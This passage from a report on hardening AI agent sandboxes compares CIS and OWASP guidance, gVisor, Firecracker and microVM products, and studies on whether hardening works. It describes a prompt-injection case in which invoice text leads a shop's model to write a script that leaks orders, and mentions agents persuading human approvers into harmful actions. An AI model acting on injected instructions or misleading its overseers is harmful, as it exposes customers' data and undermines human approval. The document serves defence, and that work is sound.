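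CIS covers tools in its companion guide for agents, *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, which calls for strict lists of permitted tools, access control on every tool call, records of each action and human approval for high-impact ones. It also encourages operators to check each proposed action against fixed rules before the agent carries it out. These are good requirements for the gateway and the proxy, but a team that audits its containers only against the Docker Benchmark won't come across them.

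Human approval suits actions that are rare and hard to undo. The shop could have an employee approve refunds above a certain amount, but it wouldn't require approval for reading an order, so approval wouldn't have stopped the invoice. NVIDIA warns that people who see many requests start approving them without reading. It also advises against remembering an approval, since an attacker can reuse permission given for a harmless purpose. The approval screen should show the order and the amount from the shop's own records, without the model's summary, to guard against ASI09, in which an agent's explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.

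### gVisor, Firecracker and Kata Containers

All of these controls depend on the script staying inside its container. The proxy and the service that starts the containers run on the host, so a script that exploits a flaw in the shared kernel can get around them, read the key and open its own connections. Three open-source projects reduce that risk.

gVisor, which the shop has already considered for its GPU, acts as a second kernel between the script and the host. An attacker has to break it first, and can then reach the host's kernel only through the few calls that gVisor itself may make. On a Docker host, the administrator installs gVisor's runtime and adds `--runtime=runsc` to the command.

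Firecracker creates microVMs, each with its own Linux kernel. A script that exploits that kernel still has to break Firecracker to reach the host, and Firecracker exposes little to attack because it emulates only a handful of devices. According to Anthropic, a Firecracker microVM can start in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory. The microVM needs no network card, because it can connect to a proxy on the host through a direct channel named vsock. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, notes that Amazon uses Firecracker for Lambda and Fargate, as do the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox for their own services.

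Kata Containers starts each Kubernetes pod in a small virtual machine and relies on a separate program to create the machine. Google's version, for example, uses Cloud Hypervisor.

NVIDIA and Anthropic disagree about how gVisor compares with a virtual machine. NVIDIA prefers full virtualisation and regards gVisor as better than a shared kernel but potentially weaker than a virtual machine. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when set up correctly, and adds that a virtual machine is only as secure as the software that runs it and emulates its devices.

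### A comparison of five sandboxes

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products for running untrusted code. They installed each with its default settings on the same physical Linux server, and assumed that the operator trusts its own machines but not the code. They ran test programs inside each sandbox to see which risky kernel features the programs could reach and which facts about the host they could read. They also studied published vulnerabilities, update habits and public testing. They didn't attempt any escapes or test Kata Containers.

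| Product | Type | Risky features in reach (of 14) | Facts about the host exposed (of 28) | Engine flaws in 24 months (escapes) | Engine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | Kernel in a process | 5 | 2 | 3 (0) | Current |
| e2b, self-hosted | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 7 | 0 | 2 (2) | Unchanged for 399 days |
| microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 11 | 0 | 0 (0) | Current |
| Daytona | Container (runc) | 11 | 10 | 4 (4) | Current |
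| arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 12 | 1 | 2 (1) | Unchanged for 471 days |

Counts of risky features can mislead because the danger depends on which kernel the features are in. In a microVM, most of them are in the guest's kernel, so an attacker who exploits one still hasn't reached the host. Daytona's 11 risky features are in the host's kernel, which makes them more dangerous than the 12 in arrakis.

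The study also measured access to the host. Even if an attacker takes over Firecracker, a filter limits it to 55 different host system calls. gVisor's filter allows 84, and the Daytona process that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined had no filter.

Daytona is a poor stand-in for a hardened container, though, because it runs containers in privileged mode, which breaks CIS item 5.5 and turns off both the seccomp filter and AppArmor. Docker's default filter blocks at least seven of the 14 features, and a container without privileged mode has no access to the three device files on the list. The shop's container would therefore probably score far below 11. A low score wouldn't prove that the container is safe, because Dirty Pipe used only ordinary system calls that the default filter allows.

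*Vulnerability history.* All four runc flaws allowed escapes, and three of them came out on the same day in November 2025. The study counted no such flaws for gVisor, whose only known escape dates from 2018. Firecracker's two flaws, both from 2026, were its first of this kind in the study's records. One could corrupt the memory of the Firecracker process, though nobody has published a complete attack that uses it. The other could overwrite files on the host. The count of zero for libkrun is weak evidence of security, because Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public testing that would have revealed flaws.

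These counts leave out the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 published flaws in the same 24 months. Most are probably useless for an escape, but any flaw that an unprivileged process can trigger could let it escape an ordinary container. Kernel flaws matter much less for gVisor, which handles most system calls itself, and for microVMs, where they mainly affect the guest.

The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. gVisor's developers fixed four recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before publishing them. Delays arose in the products built on these engines. arrakis was 12 releases behind on Cloud Hypervisor and lacked the fix for a possible escape. The default Firecracker version in self-hosted e2b still lacked the fix for the memory flaw at least 44 days after the fix was released. Daytona, with the weakest isolation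 of the five, was up to date because it gets runc from Docker's regular releases.

An operator who moves to a microVM therefore has to keep track of another piece of software. The CIS Docker Benchmark recommends keeping Docker up to date but doesn't mention Firecracker or gVisor, so an outdated sandbox passes its check, as does an outdated NVIDIA toolkit.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to rank the products overall. On resistance to escape, only gVisor meets their standard without reservations, partly because its developers test it continuously with a public tool that generates unusual system calls. Firecracker has no such tool in its public code, though Amazon may well run one internally. This evidence favours Anthropic's view over NVIDIA's, but only weakly, because a handful of flaws over two years can't establish which design is safer.

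### Google's sandbox and the CIS benchmarks

The CIS Benchmark for Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), in an item reproduced in Tenable's *5.10.3 Consider GKE Sandbox for running untrusted workloads*, recommends GKE Sandbox as an extra layer of security for clusters that several customers share. GKE Sandbox is Google's built-in way of running pods under gVisor and, more recently, in microVMs. CIS gives the example of organisations that let users upload and run code. An agent like the shop's indirectly lets customers run code, because their text determines what the model writes.

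The recommendation is mild. Its title begins with "Consider", and Trend Micro lists it at Level 2, so a cluster can meet all of Level 1 without it. Parts of the entry in edition 1.9.0 are out of date. CIS warns that the sandbox doesn't work with GPUs, but Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* lists several GPU models that work under gVisor. CIS also lists seccomp and the block on new privileges as incompatible with the sandbox, so an operator who follows the entry literally would have to give up protections that CIS recommends elsewhere.

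A more serious problem is the metadata service, which can hand out cloud credentials. According to CIS, sandboxed pods can't reach cluster metadata. Google confirms this for gVisor but not for microVMs, where the operator has to block access with a network policy. A company that follows the CIS recommendation and chooses microVMs could therefore leave the service open to model-written code.

CIS also has a separate Benchmark for GKE Autopilot, in which Google manages the machines. Edition 1.0.0 (CIS, 2024) is meant to cover only settings that customers can change. It has no sandbox item, although customers control this setting, since a pod on Autopilot runs under gVisor only if its definition requests it.

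The general Docker and Kubernetes Benchmarks have no equivalent. They recommend restricting a container on the shared kernel but don't address whether untrusted code should share that kernel. Adding `--runtime=runsc` would leave the shop's score the same and make one result misleading. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that gVisor ignores the AppArmor profile that Docker passes to it, but the container should still pass CIS's audit for item 5.2 because the audit reads Docker's record of the profile.

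### When an ordinary container is enough

Stronger isolation has drawbacks, and a hardened container is a sensible choice for many agents. By Google's figures, each microVM pod needs an extra quarter of a processor core and 130 megabytes of memory, so 100 simultaneous chats would take up 25 cores and 13 gigabytes before any script runs. A microVM pod takes one to two seconds to start, while a gVisor pod takes less than 200 milliseconds. MicroVMs also need a host that supports virtualisation, and many rented servers don't because they are virtual machines themselves.

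gVisor costs less, but its speed depends on what the code does. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly zero for pure calculation, about double the time for simple system calls, and 10 to 200 times as long for work that constantly opens and closes files. Large Python libraries open many files when they load, so an agent that analyses spreadsheets would feel this more than one that calculates refunds. Some programs don't run at all, because gVisor doesn't support every Linux feature.

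NVIDIA points out that virtualisation often adds little time compared with calling a language model, and a customer who waits five seconds for an answer is unlikely to notice another fifth of a second.

Compatibility and cost are better reasons to stay with containers, as long as a failure would do little harm. Suppose a company's agent runs scripts for its own analysts, on a patched machine that holds only data those analysts may already see. An attacker who escaped the container would gain little, and the company would do better to focus on controlling outgoing traffic and credentials. A separate kernel wouldn't have stopped the invoice attack either, because the same script, with the same key and connection, would have sent the same orders from inside a Firecracker machine.

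The shop is in a different position, because strangers influence its scripts and the host also runs the gateway, which holds the database password. Its scripts mostly do arithmetic and use no GPU, so gVisor would have few drawbacks. The one complication is the connection to the proxy, because gVisor by default doesn't let a container connect to a socket file on the host. The shop should either change that setting or keep the internal network and run the proxy there as a separate container.

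## What evidence shows that following the rules works?

There is only indirect evidence on whether companies that follow CIS and OWASP guidance suffer fewer break-ins, and much of it predates current AI software. It is much easier for an engineer to work out why a particular rule helps, such as how a read-only model folder stops an intruder from altering the shop's weights.

### Consensus at CIS, a weighted vote at OWASP

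CIS writes a Benchmark in two rounds. First, volunteer experts draft, discuss and test recommendations until they agree. After publication, anyone can comment, and the experts consider those comments for later editions. CIS gives a rationale for each recommendation, but no figure for how many attacks the setting has stopped. Consensus is therefore evidence that informed people found a setting sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the setting matters. For example, the same process produced the check for a storage driver that Docker 28 no longer contains.

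OWASP's earlier lists of risks for language-model applications were also based on the judgement of practitioners, hundreds of whom voted. The 2026 list gave the vote a weight of 75 per cent and data on real incidents 25 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026).

Accounts of the list give the size of its incident set as either 7,714, the number of records collected, or 6,639, the number with enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, explained the difference to ReversingLabs, a software supply-chain security vendor. The team collected the records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then built classifiers to read them. The 1,075 records without enough detail, about one in seven, couldn't influence the ranking.

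The project leads gave the data only a quarter of the weight because they didn't want one noisy year to overrule people who do the work. They thought a quarter was enough to move a risk by a tier where opinion and evidence differed sharply. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells application security tests, quotes the leads as saying that those disagreements "taught us more than the agreements did".

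| Risk | Practitioners' vote | Incident record | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | First | Outside the top ten | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Agrees with the record | Agrees with the vote | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | High | High | 6 | 3 |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom | Near the top | 9 | 7 |

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect", meaning that teams defend against it so heavily that few clean attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the incident data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare or if victims didn't recognise them. For example, if instructions in an invoice made the shop's model leak orders, a database might record only a data leak. Testing the explanation would require comparing similar applications with strong and weak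 defences to see whether the weakly defended ones have more incidents.

The weights alone don't explain the result either. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, and disclosure had come second in both the vote and the data, disclosure would score 2. Prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data, would score at least 3.5 and lose first place. OWASP must have combined the vote and the data in some other way, perhaps by using the size of each risk's lead in the vote. Neither Help Net Security nor Invicti gives the formula, so readers can't recalculate the list from their accounts.

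Misinformation shows the widest gap between the expert vote and the incident data, according to Invicti. Voters may have underrated it because they still picture a chatbot giving a person a wrong answer, whereas a wrong answer can now trigger a tool call or end up in production code. This is a sobering result for container security, because container settings can't prevent one of the most frequently recorded failures. The result for excessive agency is more encouraging. It ranks high in both the vote and the data, which supports limiting what the shop's scripts can reach.

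The incident data show which kinds of failure happen but not how the victims had configured their containers, so they can't show whether a memory limit or a blocked network connection would have made a difference.

### What older tests found

CIS has tried to measure the value of its general security practices, which it calls Safeguards. In its *Community Defense Model v2.0*, CIS (2021) took five common types of attack from industry reports and broke each into techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It then counted the techniques that at least one Safeguard defends against. For malware, the most basic group of Safeguards covered 77 per cent of the techniques, and the full set covered 94 per cent. For ransomware, the figures were 78 and 92 per cent.

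These are percentages of techniques, so a company that adopts the basic group won't necessarily stop 77 per cent of malware attacks. An attacker may need only one of the remaining techniques, and a Safeguard helps only if the company carries it out properly. CIS also did the mapping for its own product. The model is better evidence of which Safeguards to prioritise. The most useful across the five attack types was 4.1, on keeping a secure configuration process, which the Benchmarks support. But the model predates large-scale attacks on AI servers.

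In *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security*, Lin, Lei and colleagues (2018) collected 223 exploits that work against container platforms and ran 88 typical ones inside a container with default settings. Fifty of them, or 57 per cent, succeeded. They also found that capabilities, seccomp and systems such as AppArmor did more than namespaces and control groups to stop exploits that gain extra privileges.

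That result supports CIS items 5.2, 5.4 and 5.22, and raises a concern about the Kubernetes Benchmark, which puts capabilities and seccomp at Level 2. The 57 per cent success rate applies to the defaults, not to a container that meets the whole Benchmark. The set also included attacks on applications inside the container, which isolation isn't meant to prevent. The 2018 kernels are now obsolete, and most of their flaws have been fixed.

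In *Confine*, Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues (2020) tested how much a custom seccomp filter adds. Their tool works out which system calls an image's programs might need and blocks the rest. Across 150 public Docker images, it could block at least 145 of 326 calls for more than half the images, while Docker's default filter blocks about 44. The extra blocking closed off 51 known kernel flaws. CIS places a custom filter at Level 2, and this study is a good reason to build one for the shop's Python container, whose scripts do little more than arithmetic. A custom filter would help the inference server less because it has to let GPU commands through.

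Rose and Zhou (2020) examined five large breaches and identified hardening recommendations that might have prevented or limited each one. Five cases chosen after the fact can't establish that benchmarks lower the risk of a breach, though later researchers have cited the paper as showing this. Somebody who starts from a breach can usually find a rule that the victim broke. The paper doesn't compare the victims with companies that broke the same rules and had no breach, or followed them and had one anyway.

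Companies often break these rules. Sysdig, a vendor of container security software, reported in its *2022 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* that 76 per cent of the containers it observed ran as root, contrary to CIS Docker item 4.1. The data came from Sysdig's own customers, who may be more careful than most because they pay for a security tool, or may run more complicated systems. The figure does not measure how many of those containers were attacked, but it does mean that a study of hardening could easily find an unhardened comparison group.

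### What administrators find hard

A rule that works in a laboratory can fail in practice because people misapply it. In *From Paranoia to Compliance*, Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues (2025) studied this through questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. They found 830 posts with the tag "hardening", or with "harden" or "hardening" in the title. After removing unrelated sites and posts more than six years old, they kept 316, from June 2017 to June 2023. Three researchers labelled the posts in pairs and settled disagreements as they arose.

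Guidelines and benchmarks came up in 60 posts, and 32 of those concerned CIS. Only 22 posts concerned virtual machines or containers. One of these shows how the documents can confuse a newcomer. The writer had built a web server image and asked whether CIS hardening applied to the container or only to the host, because the tools they had found seemed to check only the host.

| Difficulty | Posts (of 316) |
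|---|---|
| Writing or finding the right configuration | 79 |
| Choosing between options | 73 |
| Lack of general knowledge | 67 |
| Finding guides, tools or images | 46 |
| Understanding or following a particular measure | 43 |
| Not understanding what a measure had done | 19 |
| Starting from a false assumption | 17 |

Ten of the 19 posts from people who didn't understand what a measure had done involved a guideline or benchmark. One administrator had removed the option to shut down a workstation without logging in and, after users complained, asked what the rule was for. Busch and colleagues interpret this as a server rule applied to desktop machines. Another followed an instruction to block all traffic by default, and the second command cut off the connection they were using to type it.

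Compliance was a common motive. Of the 53 posts whose writers acted on outside pressure, 46 mentioned regulations, standards or guidelines. Some of these writers admitted they lacked the necessary knowledge, including one who had been given a single checklist item for an operating system they didn't know. Fear of attack was more common, appearing in 72 posts, 18 of them from people who had already had a security incident. One wrote that their WordPress site had been hacked for the third time even though they had followed the hardening guidelines, but this is a single anecdote, and it is unclear how well they did so.

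Busch and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as statistics. People post when they are stuck, so the study can't show how often hardening goes smoothly, and it misses administrators who misconfigure a machine without noticing. The posts also predate most of the AI servers that companies run today. But an engineer in the shop could easily make the same mistakes, for example by removing CIS's example memory limit altogether because the inference server won't start under it. Busch and colleagues cite earlier research on 486 posts in which administrators dealt with blocked access similarly, granting far more than the task required.

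Their first recommendation is for software makers to ship secure defaults, so that operators need no expertise. Docker's default seccomp filter protects even people who have never heard of seccomp, while a Kubernetes administrator has to know enough to turn it on. Similarly, vLLM could probably improve more deployments by changing `--ipc=host` in its example command than CIS could by adding another item on shared memory.

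### Do checklists reward a score?

Critics argue that checklists lead people to pursue a good score at the expense of safety. The Stack Exchange posts and the shop's Python container partly support this. Some people in the posts were applying rules they didn't understand because an auditor wanted them to, and the container leaked customers' orders without failing a single CIS item. A score is even less informative when the scanner tests against an old edition.

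Defenders of the CIS guidance can answer that CIS leaves the runtime settings to a person's judgement and doesn't ask for a score. Scanner vendors and auditors turn those judgements into percentages. A checklist also catches what a tired expert forgot. Few engineers would defend leaving the Docker socket inside a container, but some leave it there, and an audit command finds it in seconds.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, makes a deeper criticism in the ReversingLabs article. He argues that a team can review and approve traditional software because it is fixed, but nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it produces new behaviour each time it runs. He expects security teams to respond to OWASP's advice by adding ever more gates and approval steps. He would rather they detect failures quickly, trace their cause and let the system adapt, and he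 thinks that removing an agent's agency also removes its ability to repair itself.

Maccherone is right about inspection, but the most useful limits don't depend on predicting the script. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, points out in the same article that permissions can be fixed even when a model's behaviour isn't. The shop's limit on which orders a script can read is an example. Faster feedback would come too late for the shop, because it can't take back stolen data. Feedback is better for failures that build up slowly, such as an agent stuck in a loop and running up a bill.

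A CIS score is therefore best treated as a minimum, alongside a test of whether data can be stolen. The shop can run a script that tries to fetch another customer's order and send it to an outside address. If the script succeeds, customer data is exposed whatever the score.

### Security vendors as authors and sponsors

Companies that sell security products help write the guidance and pay for some of it. When the OWASP GenAI Security Project released its 2026 list, it announced F5 and WitnessAI as new gold sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as new silver sponsors. Palo Alto Networks said it had contributed to the list. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company. The project also runs a directory of AI security products. CIS has similar ties through its co-authors from Docker and VMware and through the security products it sells.

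Vendors could steer the guidance toward problems that their products claim to solve. Prompt injection is a possible example. Many vendors sell filters for it, and practitioners voted it first, but the incident record alone would have left it out of the top ten. Vendor influence could explain the gap between the vote and the incident record, but so could the defence effect. OWASP could help separate these explanations by publishing the votes of people who work for security vendors alongside everyone else's.

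The advice is evidence against strong vendor bias. OWASP assumes that somebody will fool the model, which is a weak argument for buying a filter. Removing a tool, narrowing a key's permissions or starting a container with no network requires no licence fees. The incident data, which carry a quarter of the weight in OWASP's ranking, also leave vendors less room to influence the results, and excessive agency would have risen without their help.

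Excluding vendors would also deprive OWASP and CIS of expertise, because vendors hold much of the knowledge of how attacks on AI systems work. Wiz found several of the flaws in NVIDIA's toolkit, and Oligo documented the attacks on Ray servers. OWASP and CIS get that knowledge at little expense, and their documents are free to read.

Influence would be harder to spot in what a document leaves out, such as whether untrusted code should share the host's kernel. A group that includes Docker employees has little reason to raise that question. But the omission may be innocent, since the general Kubernetes Benchmark leaves it out too.

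### A study that could measure outcomes

None of these studies measured whether harm is less common in AI workloads that follow the rules than in those that don't. CIS counted techniques, Lin et al. and Ghavamnia et al. tested ordinary containers, and Busch et al. read questions.

A laboratory could make a useful start in a few weeks by testing the shop's three containers in four configurations: default settings, CIS Level 1, both CIS levels, and both levels plus OWASP's rules on outgoing traffic and credentials. It would run the same attacks against each configuration, such as a malicious pickle file, a command sent to an open Ray server, a crafted image that exploits an old NVIDIA toolkit, and the invoice. For each attack, it would record whether the attacker ran code, read a key, sent data out or reached the host. The invoice attack would need many repetitions with varied wording, because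 a model doesn't write the same script every time. The attackers should also know the defences, since real attackers adapt to them.

Such a test would show which attacks the rules block, but not how much harm they prevent, because that depends on how often each attack happens. Measuring that harm requires data from real operators, and simply comparing companies that follow CIS with those that don't would mislead researchers. Companies that follow CIS tend to have larger security teams, so they might have fewer incidents for reasons other than the rules.

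A cloud provider could test whether hardening works by offering a free, ready-made hardened setup to a randomly chosen half of its customers with AI servers. After a year, it would compare everyone who received the offer, whether or not they accepted, with everyone who didn't. Random assignment would spread well-staffed companies roughly evenly between the two groups. The provider could count cryptocurrency mining on customers' GPUs and the use of stolen cloud credentials in its own records, so it wouldn't have to rely on victims to notice and report attacks.

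The difficulty is that such a trial may need thousands of customers. Suppose 2 per cent of customers have such an incident in a year and hardening halves that to 1 per cent. The usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, gives about 2,300 customers per group. If only half of those offered hardening accept it, the difference between the groups shrinks to half a percentage point, and each group needs about 10,800. If 20 per cent of customers have an incident each year, hardening still halves that, and every customer accepts, about 200 per group would be enough.
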